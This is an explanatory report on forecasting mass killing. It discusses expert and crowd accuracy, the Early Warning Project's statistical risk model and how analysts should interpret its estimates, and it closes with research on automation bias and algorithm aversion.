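Ulfelder went further and argued that models should give more accurate warnings than experts do. His evidence was the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had scored 27,000 probability judgements by experts on political and economic outcomes in 55 countries over 20 years. *Expert Judgment in Early Warnings of Mass Violence* (Tetlock 2011) reports that 35 percent of the experts could not beat random guessing, and 60 percent could not beat simple rules that extrapolated from past trends. Events that experts gave a 90 percent chance happened about 68 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time.

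People often exaggerate Tetlock's results. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wisdom of the Crowds Tackles Atrocity Risk* (2017) says that, in Tetlock's view, experts forecast worse than blind guessing, but by his own figures about two-thirds of them did better. The comparison between experts and extrapolation also does not apply neatly to mass killing, because extrapolating from last year would mean answering "no" for almost every country.

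Tetlock expects experts to forecast mass killing particularly badly because it is both rare and momentous. He says that they often mix facts with values and exaggerate the chance of events they want others to worry about, which makes their estimates hard to correct. In his data on ordinary political questions, events that experts gave a 10 percent chance happened about three times as often as they predicted. A correction based on those data would raise a Talvara specialist's 10 percent estimate of mass killing, making it worse, because the true risk is probably below 10 percent.

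Human judgement did better in the forecasting tournaments that followed, though expertise did not especially. From 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded a contest in which teams collected probabilities from thousands of people on questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It trained its volunteers, put them in teams and averaged their forecasts, which were more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. However, the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, and it is unclear how well that market reflected what the responsible specialists thought.

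Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used this project's data on 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions. An average that gave more weight to accurate forecasters and to those who updated often reached a near-perfect AUROC of 0.985, better than the more elaborate methods in the study. This score can't be fairly compared with the Early Warning Project's 0.85, because some of the forecasts were made only a day before the event, when the answer to many questions must have been fairly obvious, and the questions were not about events as rare as mass killing.

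Martin also summarises a 2023 review of what predicts forecasting skill. The best predictor was a person's past accuracy, followed by how close their forecasts were to the consensus, habits such as frequent updating, and traits such as intelligence. Measures of expertise came last, but these were things like knowledge tests, which don't capture experience such as ten years of contacts in Darfur. Other research on the tournament did find that people with more political knowledge forecast better.

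Practice seems to matter a great deal. In the tournament that Good Authority describes, participants faced almost 200 questions over two years and made an average of 121 forecasts each. They saw their scores and rankings as each question closed, so they could learn from their mistakes. A specialist in mass killing in one country gets hardly any such feedback. At the historical rate of 1.4 percent a year, an average country has an onset about once in 70 years, and someone who watched it for 40 years would have about a 57 percent chance of seeing none (0.986^40).

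Experts and skilled generalists forecast about equally well overall in the most recent comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and compares their accuracy on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Some were specialists in those subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Language models have since caught up with superforecasters on one public test, according to the same institute, though Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, questions what that test measures.

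None of these studies compares country specialists with a statistical model in forecasting political violence. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) note in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* that even direct comparisons between models and crowds are rare. Their own experiment is among the largest to have used both. Between April and November 2019, 1,085 people answered 398 questions on subjects including battle deaths, elections, disease and oil prices. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so they were not area experts. About half used a platform without machine forecasts. The rest used one where some could see a model's forecast for certain questions, and its designers combined people's answers with those of the models.

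The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

B = Σ (p − o)²

In this formula, p is the probability that a forecaster gave to each possible answer, and o is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The best combined system scored 0.3065 and the best human-only system 0.3398, so the combination was about 10 percent better. Nearly all of this gain came from a better way of averaging people's forecasts and from having more of them. Adding the models' forecasts at the last stage accounted for only about 3 percent of the gain, though some participants had already seen a model's forecast by then.

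Benjamin and colleagues expect models to forecast best where historical data are plentiful, and people to forecast best where data are sparse or circumstances have changed. By that reasoning, people should have an advantage in forecasting mass killing. But Tetlock expects people to forecast such events worst, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question.

Tetlock advised asking specialists for the knowledge that goes into a probability instead of the probability itself. He thought they were good at finding past situations that resemble the present one, including those in which no killing followed. In his view, they can also say in advance which events should change an observer's mind, and how much more likely those events would be if a country were heading for mass violence. They know who is well placed to judge a particular risk, how much power the main actors have and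 how badly each wants to prevail. Other people, trained in probability, would then turn the specialists' answers into a forecast. Tetlock's team had only begun to try this, so it was a proposal, not a finding. It would suit the analyst on Talvara, who has a good idea of what the militia leaders want but no particular reason to know whether the risk is 6 or 12 percent.

### The Early Warning Project's experts and crowds

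Around the end of 2013, the Early Warning Project began collecting probabilities from an online pool of "topical and area experts" (Ulfelder, quoted in Appel 2014, *An Atrocity Early Warning System*). Ulfelder told The Forward, in *Can New Number Crunchers Predict Upcoming Genocide*, that individual experts are poor at predicting rare and complex events but that groups are pretty good at it. The pool's design borrowed from the Good Judgment Project. Members chose which questions to answer, saw the group's overall estimate, discussed it with each other and changed their forecasts whenever they liked. The organisers looked for people with regional knowledge because political knowledge had helped forecasters in the Good Judgment tournament, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *What Makes Good Forecasters*.

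The pool had dozens of members, few of whom are likely to have had the kind of local information that activists had about El Geneina. When the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum published one of the pool's forecasts about Ukraine, it warned that probably none of the contributors was on the scene or knew what the groups involved were planning. The pool therefore tested informed observers more than local experts. Its early results were encouraging, though Ulfelder thought the record too short to grade. No state-led mass killing clearly began in 2014, but Iraq and Myanmar came closest, and the pool had identified both early in the year as among the most likely candidates.

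In December 2013 the team also tried a simpler method, an open survey that showed people two countries at a time and asked which was more likely to see a new mass killing. It drew 4,929 votes in 147 sessions. According to Early Warning Project's *Relative Risks of State-Led Mass Killing Onset in 2014*, a country's score was the estimated chance that it was at greater risk than another country chosen at random, not its probability of a mass killing. Voting was anonymous, at least two people voted in more than one session, and the organisers suspected that some respondents had confused the risk of a new episode with the severity of an existing one. The survey became annual, and its results helped the project choose which countries to have a crowd monitor more closely, according to Nesta, a British research foundation.

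The organisers of the first pool had recruited for expertise, but by 2016 the Early Warning Project was putting its questions on Good Judgment Open, where anyone could answer. Its *About Crowd Forecasting* states that expert forecasts are no more accurate than public ones and that larger groups do better.

The crowd's clearest miss came that year, when 283 people made 1,352 forecasts on whether a new mass killing would begin in Ethiopia before 2017. Their final estimate was 5 percent, but the project decided that one had begun (Good Judgment Open, *Will there be a new episode of mass killing in Ethiopia*, 2016). A forecast of 5 percent for something that happens has a Brier score of 1.8, close to the worst possible. The project's statistical assessment had placed Ethiopia among the 20 countries at greatest risk.

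This is not clearly a win for the model, because a place in the top 20 is compatible with an estimate of about 5 percent. In later editions, the 30th country on the list typically had around 4 percent. A single miss at 5 percent is also weak evidence against the crowd, since about one such forecast in 20 should come true. The timing is stronger evidence, because the question closed at the end of November, when nearly all of the year's violence had already happened. Forecasters may have failed to follow events, or they may have misjudged how the project would classify the killings. Misjudging the classification would point to a weakness in the question as much as in the crowd.

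Myanmar in 2017 shows that a crowd can update its forecast within weeks, which a yearly model cannot do, but that the update can still come too late for most victims. Attacks on the Rohingya minority began on 25 August. The crowd's estimate of the chance that an armed group would systematically kill at least 1,000 civilians within the year was still 8 percent on 31 August and had risen to 55 percent by 18 September. Médecins Sans Frontières later estimated that security forces had killed at least 6,700 Rohingya between 25 August and 24 September.

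The questions from that period are also poorly suited to comparing the crowd with the model, because they no longer covered only onsets. Any campaign that killed 1,000 civilians within the 12 months counted, even if it had begun earlier. Good Judgment Open recorded a "yes" for four of the 17 countries in the round that began in April 2017: Iraq, Myanmar, South Sudan and the Philippines. The project had already dated the onset in the Philippines to 2016. The next round overlapped with this one by nine months and counted Myanmar and the Philippines again, so the six "yes" outcomes across the two rounds are not six separate tests.

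Interest also faded. For Mali, the number of forecasters fell from 112 in 2016 to 79 in the 2017–18 round and 29 in the 2018–19 round, when they made only 57 forecasts. Each time, the crowd correctly forecast that no mass killing would happen there, with final estimates of 0, 1 and 10 percent, but a forecaster who always gave 0 percent would have done slightly better. The project was still opening new questions in the spring of 2019. Early Warning Project's *Public Opinion Pool* later announced a pause to analyse the data, and the project does not seem to have published an overall score. The same page lists as a benefit that participants' comments let the staff see how people were interpreting events in each country.

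### Fear, loyalty and access

Expert pools and field visits both depend on people being able to find out what is happening and report it. Victor Okorie of Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria, another contributor to the collection by Zapata and colleagues, describes several things that can prevent this. Researchers feel loyal to their own countries and communities. Many need official approval for their work, and an institution can refuse it even when witnesses want to talk. In a repressive state, researchers who publish unwelcome findings may go to prison. As a result, the available evidence may be limited to what the authorities tolerate.

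Okorie's main example is the Nigerian civil war of 1967–70, in which the government blockaded the secessionist region of Biafra and many Igbo people starved. Britain, which had an interest in the outcome, sent a team to assess the situation. By Okorie's account, the team stayed in Lagos and wrote its report without entering Igbo territory, and the report served to justify the blockade. He blames the team's loyalty to Britain. Fear was also a factor, as the Nigerian government jailed the writer Wole Soyinka for his views during the war.

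Lack of access would have made that report unreliable whatever the team's loyalties. Okorie's argument is weaker when he suggests that scholars who partly agreed with the report may also have been moved by loyalty or fear. He gives no evidence about their motives, and someone on the other side could make the same claim about scholars who call the events genocide. Group membership is a reason to check an account against others, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

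Okorie argues that interviewing only potential victims is likely to produce many false positives, and interviewing only potential perpetrators many false negatives. People who have lived through persecution understandably fear the worst, and those preparing an attack have good reason to deny it. He wants researchers to study both groups and to be open about their own position, so that readers can judge how far it has shaped the result. If the two visitors to Talvara spoke only to the threatened community, they should state that in their report.

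The usual remedy for a doubtful source is to find other sources. Just Security recommends overlapping sources, so that local monitors and satellite images can still provide evidence if a government shuts down the internet during an election. After the attack on the railway station in Kramatorsk, Ukraine, in April 2022, investigators combined witness testimony, video, satellite images and data on how the munitions behave. Together these contradicted Russia's denial of responsibility and were much harder to dismiss than any one of them would have been alone.

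How much an extra source helps depends on whether it is independent of the others. Suppose that each of three people in Talvara has a 20 percent chance of wrongly reporting that a militia is gathering. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three make this false report is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. If all three heard the story from one trader, the chance is still 20 percent, even though the analyst has three reports. People who fled the same village or fear the same police may also share an error when interviewed.

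Data can have this problem too. In Myanmar, the government kept outsiders away from the Rohingya areas, and datasets built from news reports gave far lower death tolls than Médecins Sans Frontières did. Another dataset built from the same news would have seemed to confirm the low figure. The Médecins Sans Frontières estimate was valuable because it was independent of those reports. It came from surveys of refugees in Bangladesh, who could speak out of reach of Myanmar's army.

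Sometimes there is no alternative to relying on judgement. In 2018, few or no journalists and aid organisations could operate in South Sudan, and Zapata had to decide whether a mass killing had taken place there in the previous 12 months. The recorded deaths were below the threshold, and she answered "no", but acknowledged that it was impossible to tell whether the worst of the violence had ended or the deaths had not been recorded yet.

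## How analysts read a risk estimate and handle a surprising one

South Sudan ranked 86th in the Early Warning Project's 2023–24 assessment and 18th in the next one. An analyst who sees such a jump has to work out whether the danger has grown or only the estimate has. To do so, she needs to know exactly which event the estimate refers to, how the estimate compares with the average, which variables account for it, what has happened since the data cutoff, and how stable the country's rank has been.

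### The event and the average risk

Myanmar had the third-highest risk estimate in the world for 2024–25, at 10.1 percent, although three mass killings were already under way there. By the Early Warning Project's count, the state had been killing civilians from ethnic minorities in the east since 1948, Rohingya since 2016 and suspected opponents of military rule since 2021. The 10.1 percent was the estimated chance that a new mass killing would begin, by another perpetrator or against another group. A hurried reader could mistake it for the chance that the existing violence would continue, which was very high.

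The project's staff then considered what such an onset might look like. They thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that the army would target a new group, because it had already attacked so many. But many non-state armed groups were also active, and one, the Arakan Army, had reportedly killed nearly 200 fleeing Rohingya civilians in a drone strike. None of this reasoning came from the model, which gives one figure for all possible perpetrators and victims.

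Myanmar's estimated risk was about six times the 1.6 percent average, but it still implied a 90 percent chance that no new mass killing would begin. An analyst who reports only one of these facts will leave readers too alarmed or too reassured.

She should also compare countries within the same edition. Landau's *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment* gives Afghanistan's 6.5 percent as the highest estimate for 2023–24. A year later, four countries were above 10 percent. Real events may explain some of that difference, but the project had also made small adjustments to its data and model. If one country's estimate rises from 5 to 7 percent while most others rise in proportion, its position relative to them has hardly changed.

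### Which variables account for the estimate

For each country it discusses, the project names the variables that account for most of the estimate. For Chad, which ranked first in 2024–25, these were a 2021 coup, political killings that top leaders approve or incite, a past mass killing, and high infant mortality.

In a logistic regression, an analyst can work out each variable's contribution by comparing the country with a reference country:

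cⱼ = bⱼ (xⱼ − rⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the contribution of variable j, bⱼ is its coefficient, xⱼ is the country's value and rⱼ is the reference country's value. The contributions add up to the difference between the two countries' values of z, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the reference country has a risk of 1.6 percent, so its z is ln(0.016/0.984), or −4.12. Talvara, the invented country, has a risk of 6 percent, so its z is −2.75. The difference of 1.37 might consist of 0.70 for the coup attempt, 0.50 for a past mass killing, 0.37 for infant mortality and −0.20 for a small population.

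Because each variable multiplies the odds, its effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the analyst adds the variables. The coup attempt raises the estimate from 1.6 to about 3.2 percent if added first, and from about 3.1 to 6 percent if added last. Writing that the coup attempt doubled Talvara's odds in the model is therefore safer than writing that it accounts for three percentage points of the risk.

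An analyst can also use a list of contributions to anticipate changes in an estimate. The coup variable covers only the past five years, and coups in 2021 helped raise the estimates for Chad, Sudan and Myanmar. If no one attempts another coup in those countries, the variable will return to zero and their estimates will drop, even if the countries are as dangerous as before.

Region helps explain two rankings that the project called unexpectedly low in 2024–25. Venezuela ranked 81st, although nearly eight million people had fled since 2014 and UN investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had committed crimes against humanity. Haiti ranked 96th, although gangs had killed at least 115 people in one attack in October 2024. The main factor lowering Venezuela's estimate was its location in the Americas. The main factors lowering Haiti's were its location and a V-Dem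 rating that civil liberties vary little across the country.

The model has a yes-or-no variable for every region except Africa, which serves as the comparison. If the coefficient for the Americas were −1, for example, a country there would have 37 percent (e^−1) of the odds of an African country with the same values on every other variable. Region presumably reflects conditions that have made mass killing rarer in the Americas and that no other variable measures. A Venezuela specialist can ask whether those conditions still hold there. If they no longer hold, the model cannot account for the change, because Venezuela's region stays the same.

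But the low ranks also have a simpler explanation. The project notes that abuses in Venezuela were widespread but had not included large-scale killing. In Haiti, several gangs and the security forces were killing people independently of one another, and none had systematically targeted a specific group. Someone can therefore consider Haiti one of the most violent places in the world and still accept a low estimate for this particular event.

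### Changes on the ground, in the records and in the model

Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th in the risk ranking in 2024–25, mainly for two reasons. V-Dem now recorded that the government banned some political parties, and the Early Warning Project had only just added to its data a mass killing that it dated to 2019. An analyst who attributed the rise to a sharp increase in danger over the past year would have been wrong about much of it.

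South Sudan's data had hardly changed. The project attributed the country's rise of 68 places to minor changes in the model, which it said can have this effect when the outcome is rare and the model has many variables. Because the model is fitted to so few onsets, a small correction can shift weight from one variable to another that usually moves with it, which changes the estimate for a country where the two differ. Many countries also have similar, low estimates, so a small change in probability can move a country many places in the ranking. South Sudan was no longer in the top 30 in the next assessment, the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, which covers 2025–26.

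The top of the list changes less from year to year. Nine of the ten highest-ranked countries in 2024–25 were still in the top ten a year later. Nigeria replaced Ethiopia, which fell to 13th. Landau treats a high rank over several years as a strong reason for policymakers to pay attention. Pakistan, for example, has been in the top ten since 2014. A single year's rank deserves less weight, particularly if it changed sharply from the year before.

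South Sudan's disappearance from the top 30 did not justify less concern, because the 2025–26 estimates used data from 2024, before the fighting got worse. FEWS NET (2026), a famine early warning network, reported that fighting had intensified in Jonglei, Upper Nile and other areas in 2025 and early 2026. Clashes in Upper Nile and Jonglei displaced at least 230,000 people, according to a report on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. In November 2026 Amnesty International accused the government and the UN of failing to heed warnings of a massacre in which more than 200 people died, according to Hindustan Times' *S.Sudan, UN failed to heed massacre warnings* (2026).

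These events do not prove the estimate wrong. The project already counted two mass killings in South Sudan as under way since 2013, so much of the new violence might belong to those episodes, and a massacre of 200 people is below the threshold for a new mass killing. But the events do show that readers can infer little about civilians' safety from a country's absence from the list.

### Testing a change on Bangladesh

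An analyst who knows the data are out of date can update the estimate with a tool on the project's website. When she changes a variable's value, the tool recalculates the country's probability and rank while holding the other variables constant. She can enter a coup that happened after the data's cutoff date, test the effect of a hypothetical war, or replace a rating she thinks is wrong.

The project demonstrates the tool on Bangladesh, which ranked 13th in 2024–25 with an estimate of 4.9 percent based on data from 2023. In 2024, state forces killed hundreds of civilians while suppressing mass protests. If the user changes the variable for political killings, the estimate rises to 8 percent and Bangladesh moves up to 6th.

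According to the Early Warning Project's *Data Dictionary*, this variable is 1 if a country has V-Dem's worst rating and 0 otherwise. The worst rating means that political killings are systematic and that top leaders typically incite and approve them. A country could therefore fall from the best rating to the second worst without any change in this variable, and its estimate could then jump when it fell to the worst. Someone who changes the value to 1 for Bangladesh is entering her own judgement that the killings had become systematic and that the country's leaders approved of them, rather than the number of people who died.

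Analysts can also calculate the variable's approximate weight from the two estimates. The switch raises the odds from 0.052 (0.049/0.951) to 0.087 (0.08/0.92), which multiplies them by about 1.7.

Bangladesh had fallen to 18th in the project's next ranking, which used data from 2024. The 8 percent was a correct answer to a hypothetical question, but it would have been a poor forecast of the next estimate.

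### Predictors and causes

In the Bangladesh example, the 3.1 percentage points are the difference between the model's estimates for two sets of values that differ only in the variable for systematic political killings. The coefficient for that variable comes from past associations. Governments that order political killings also tend to differ from others in ways that no variable measures, and the coefficient reflects some of those differences. The calculation therefore does not show that such killings would add 3.1 percentage points to the risk, or that preventing them would avert that increase.

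The comparison may also describe a situation that could not arise. Leaders who began to order killings would probably also tighten censorship and repress civic groups, but the tool leaves those variables unchanged. The user could change them too and get a more realistic picture, but the result still wouldn't estimate what the killings themselves would cause.

The mistake matters most when someone chooses a policy. A ban on some parties was one of the main contributors to South Sudan's estimate in 2024–25. Suppose a diplomat therefore persuades the government to lift the ban. Once V-Dem records the change, the estimate will fall by the same amount whether or not the ban was a cause of the risk. Civilians may well be safer if the ban had been driving excluded politicians towards armed revolt. But if it was only a sign that the government intended to crush its rivals, the government can still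 do so after legalising their parties.

People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that nothing can be done because a country's main risk factors are its population, its region and its past. The mayor in Talvara, who is not among the model's variables, may be the best hope of preventing an attack. Some predictors may also be causes. Political killings with official approval quite plausibly make mass killing more likely, but an analyst who believes this has to support it with other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved or a comparison of similar places.

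More complex models need other methods of explanation, and these have the same limit. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) use three methods to explain the forecasts of a neural network that predicts conflict deaths up to 12 months ahead. "Gates" are weights that the model learns for each variable, under an elastic-net penalty. Ablation measures how much worse the forecasts become without a given variable. An elasticity is the percentage by which a forecast changes when a variable rises by one percent.

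An ablation result shows how removing a variable affects the model's accuracy over many forecasts, while an elasticity shows how a forecast responds to a change in an input. A small ablation result or a zero coefficient does not show that a variable is irrelevant, because another variable may carry the same information.

Iacus and colleagues found that recent violence and violence nearby contributed most to the short-term forecasts, and that slowly changing country characteristics added little. This is consistent with the Early Warning Project's reliance on such characteristics, because that project forecasts onsets rather than monthly deaths. In their summary, Iacus and colleagues also call climate stress a "primary driver" in some regions. Their methods can support this claim if it means that the forecasts there depend heavily on climate data, but cannot show that drought caused the deaths.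 Climate data might instead improve the forecasts by tracking the seasons when armed groups can move.

A simpler solution is to build a model small enough to need no special explanation. Baillie, Howe and colleagues propose two such models of political instability, each a logistic regression with three predictors. A reader can follow every step from the data to the forecast, but those steps don't explain why a country became unstable.

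An analyst could write of Talvara, "The estimate is high mainly because of the coup attempt and a past mass killing, which have often preceded new mass killings elsewhere." To write that the coup attempt has put a community in danger, she needs evidence from Talvara.

### How India's ranking was received

Journalists and commentators made several of these mistakes when covering India's fourth place in the 2025–26 ranking. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* reported the probability as 75 percent instead of the 7.5 percent that The Wire gave. The Clarion India article also wrongly listed hate speech among the model's inputs.

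*The red flags all around us*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper DT Next, wrongly counted the deaths of insurgents and soldiers towards a mass killing. It noted that security forces had killed 317 Maoists and more than 100 terrorists in 2025 and that these groups had killed more than 75 state personnel, and concluded that India was already well on the way to 1,000 deaths. The editorial was more careful about causes. It considered mass violence obviously more likely in India than in Greenland, and it recognised that the model treats a large population as a correlate, not a cause.

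The AIDEM's *India as a Global Flashpoint* (2026) overstated the change when it called India's fourth-place ranking the sharpest deterioration in the country's risk profile in nearly three decades of global assessments. The Early Warning Project has published its assessments only since 2014, and India had once ranked second, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Rising Mass Atrocity Risks in India*. India was also in the top ten in 2024–25. The article also mixed the model's result with a separate museum brief on the treatment of religious minorities, which wrongly makes the statistical estimate look like a finding about Muslims in particular.

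News reports disagreed even about how India ranked against other countries. The Wire reported that India had the highest risk of any country without an ongoing mass killing, while DT Next ranked it second, behind Chad. The 2024–25 assessment mentioned no ongoing mass killing in Chad, so DT Next is probably right unless the project has recorded one since.

*Sufi Islamic Board Objects To US Holocaust Museum’s India* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the Sufi Islamic Board, an Indian Muslim organisation, wrote to the museum calling the warning factually incorrect and sensationalist, and denying that a "holocaust" was imminent. A 7.5 percent risk leaves a 92.5 percent chance that no mass killing will begin, so it does not mean that a holocaust is imminent. The board also asked the museum to check its claims on the ground and to speak to a wider range of Indian Muslims. Visitors could not verify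 the 7.5 percent figure by talking to people, but they could question the ratings behind it and test a specialist's account of the danger.

The museum had published one such account when India ranked second, from Waris Husain, a human rights lawyer giving his own views rather than the museum's. He considered Kashmir the region to watch, but thought the army was unlikely to commit a mass atrocity there because it was preoccupied with harassing and monitoring people. In Uttar Pradesh, he expected mob violence by street gangs and paramilitary groups. He named the 2024 election, a border clash with Pakistan and a terrorist attack as possible triggers. He may be wrong, but people in those places can dispute his claims with evidence, which is hard to do with a national probability.

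### When the estimate and the expert disagree

Indonesia ranked 14th in 2023–24, which surprised some observers because it is one of the world's largest democracies. Landau writes that when the project's staff discussed the result with country experts, they pointed to rising tension and violence between the government and Indigenous Papuans who support independence. The surprised observers had apparently been thinking of the country as a whole rather than Papua.

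When a country's result differs from what experts expect, the project advises users to analyse the country more deeply and revisit their assumptions, but it does not set out the steps. Analysts can start with the explanations for the difference that are easiest to check.

| Possible reason for the gap | How to check it | What to do if it explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write down who the expert fears will kill whom, where, and whether it has already started | Report both judgements, since they concern different events |
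| Old data | List what has happened since the data closed and any ratings the expert disputes, then try the changes in the tool | Report the published estimate and the adjusted one |
| Model noise | Compare the country's ranks over several years, and see whether its data changed or only the model | Give the latest rank little weight |
| Missing information | Ask what the expert knows that no variable records | Look for independent confirmation |
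| The expert's assumption | Ask for a probability, and for evidence that would change it | Compare the assumption with what happened in similar countries |

An analyst can work through the first three rows at her desk in a day or so, and more than one may apply. In South Sudan, the estimate differed from what observers could see because of the definition, the age of the data and noise in the model.

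Asking for a probability sometimes resolves an apparent disagreement with the model. An expert may find it absurd that Talvara ranks 12th in the world but, when pressed for a number, put its risk at 5 percent. That matches the model's estimate, and her objection was to the countries Talvara was ranked alongside.

Missing information and mistaken assumptions are the hardest to tell apart, because an expert may state both with the same confidence. An expert who says "The army will not fire on civilians" could be relying on last week's conversations with officers, or only on the army not having done so before. The analyst can ask how the expert knows, when anyone last tested the claim, and what the expert would expect to see in the coming weeks if it were wrong. An expert with real information can usually answer the first question with names and dates. An expert whose mind nothing could change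 is probably relying on an assumption.

Even real information can justify a smaller adjustment than it seems to. Talvara's 6 percent is roughly an average over past countries with similar values on the model's variables. Militia leaders were also calling a community traitors in some of those countries, so the news from Talvara is a reason to go above 6 percent only to the extent that such talk was more common where killing followed than where it didn't. The expert should also check whether her news is already in the data. Anger over the coup attempt, for instance, is partly there because the model includes the coup attempt.

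Analysts will naturally use this procedure on results that look wrong. South Sudan's rise to 18th place came from minor changes to the model, but the ranking would have looked about right to many people who follow the country, and they would have had little reason to question it. An office that reviews only surprising results will miss errors that fit its expectations, so it should also check a few results that nobody disputes.

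### How intelligence analysts reason in practice

*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence on how analysts reason. They interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts who worked on subjects such as cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each analyst described one memorable task from start to finish, and the interviewer asked what they had done and what expertise it had required. The tasks did not involve country risk scores, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people read them.

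The analysts started by recognising what kind of problem they had, rather than by weighing all the evidence evenly. They used intuition to fill the gaps with a provisional story, then questioned its main points as they gathered more information. Four of the six said that colleagues challenged their conclusions, often by making them argue their case. Four also said they kept a record of their judgements and caveats, traceable to the original reports.

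If atrocity analysts work in the same way, they will already have an explanation of events in a country when they see its risk estimate, and they can easily explain away an estimate that doesn't fit. Peer challenge and record-keeping would help, since a colleague can ask whether "the data are out of date" is the analyst's real reason for dismissing the estimate or just a convenient one.

The study probably shows analysts at their best, because they chose which task to describe and reconstructed their reasoning afterwards, when a messy process tends to look more orderly. One researcher did all the coding, though the analysts checked the diagrams summarising their accounts.

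Hepenstal and colleagues also warn against automating the routine parts of the work. Analysts learn what is normal for their subject by reading report after report, and they rely on this knowledge to notice changes. Software that extracted names and events into a database would save them time, but they might gradually lose that ability. The same could happen to a country analyst who stops reading the local news because the ranking shows nothing unusual. She would be less likely to notice in August that a postponed election matters, and less able to judge in December whether the new estimate makes sense.

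## How people misuse a machine's advice, and what helps

An analyst who stops following a country because its risk estimate is low is showing automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice too readily. Algorithm aversion means rejecting it too readily, often after seeing the machine err. Both have led to deaths in air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and shot it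 down.

At an early warning desk, automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission. An analyst would commit the first if she passed on a high estimate for Talvara, the invented country, without noticing that it depends on a mistaken rating. An error of omission would be overlooking reports of militia recruitment in a country ranked 90th because nothing in the ranking prompted her to look. Omission is probably the greater danger here, since a list of each year's 30 highest-risk countries misses about a third of onsets.

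An office might show algorithm aversion if it flagged Talvara last year, saw nothing happen and now ignores the new estimate. A forecast of 6 percent can easily look wrong when no mass killing follows, although that alone doesn't make it wrong. When only about one flag in 20 is followed by a mass killing, the office will see many of these apparent mistakes.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number already seen. An analyst who would have put Talvara's risk at 15 percent from her own knowledge might read the model's 6 percent and settle on 7, believing she had reached it independently. Anchoring is hard to detect afterwards because nobody knows what she would have said without seeing the model's estimate.

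### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. People changed 23 percent of their answers.

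Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But the recommendations were right or wrong at random, and someone who switched from a wrong answer to a right one had used the advice well. The switching rates alone therefore can't show who relied on the advice too much.

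Kahn and colleagues looked at wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, including those in which the advice was right, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

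This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the reason. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but not for everything that distinguishes people admitted to West Point.

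Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch answers, apparently including those whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The cadets' 229 "rejections" come from 516 trials, about half of which had correct advice. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who could usually identify the aircraft unaided.

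The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the "untested" one, so the cadets were responding to a label, though Kahn and colleagues see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An early warning office that calls its model "validated" may get the same deference whether or not the validation was any good.

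### Rejecting good advice

The standard evidence for algorithm aversion is a set of five studies with 2,367 participants in total, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three studies, participants forecast how well business students had done, using eight facts from each application. In the other two, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others saw a person's forecasts, both sets of forecasts, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's accuracy or on a person's, usually their own.

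The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this was clearly true even of participants who had seen the model do better than the person. Seeing a person's errors, which were usually larger, did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose the person.

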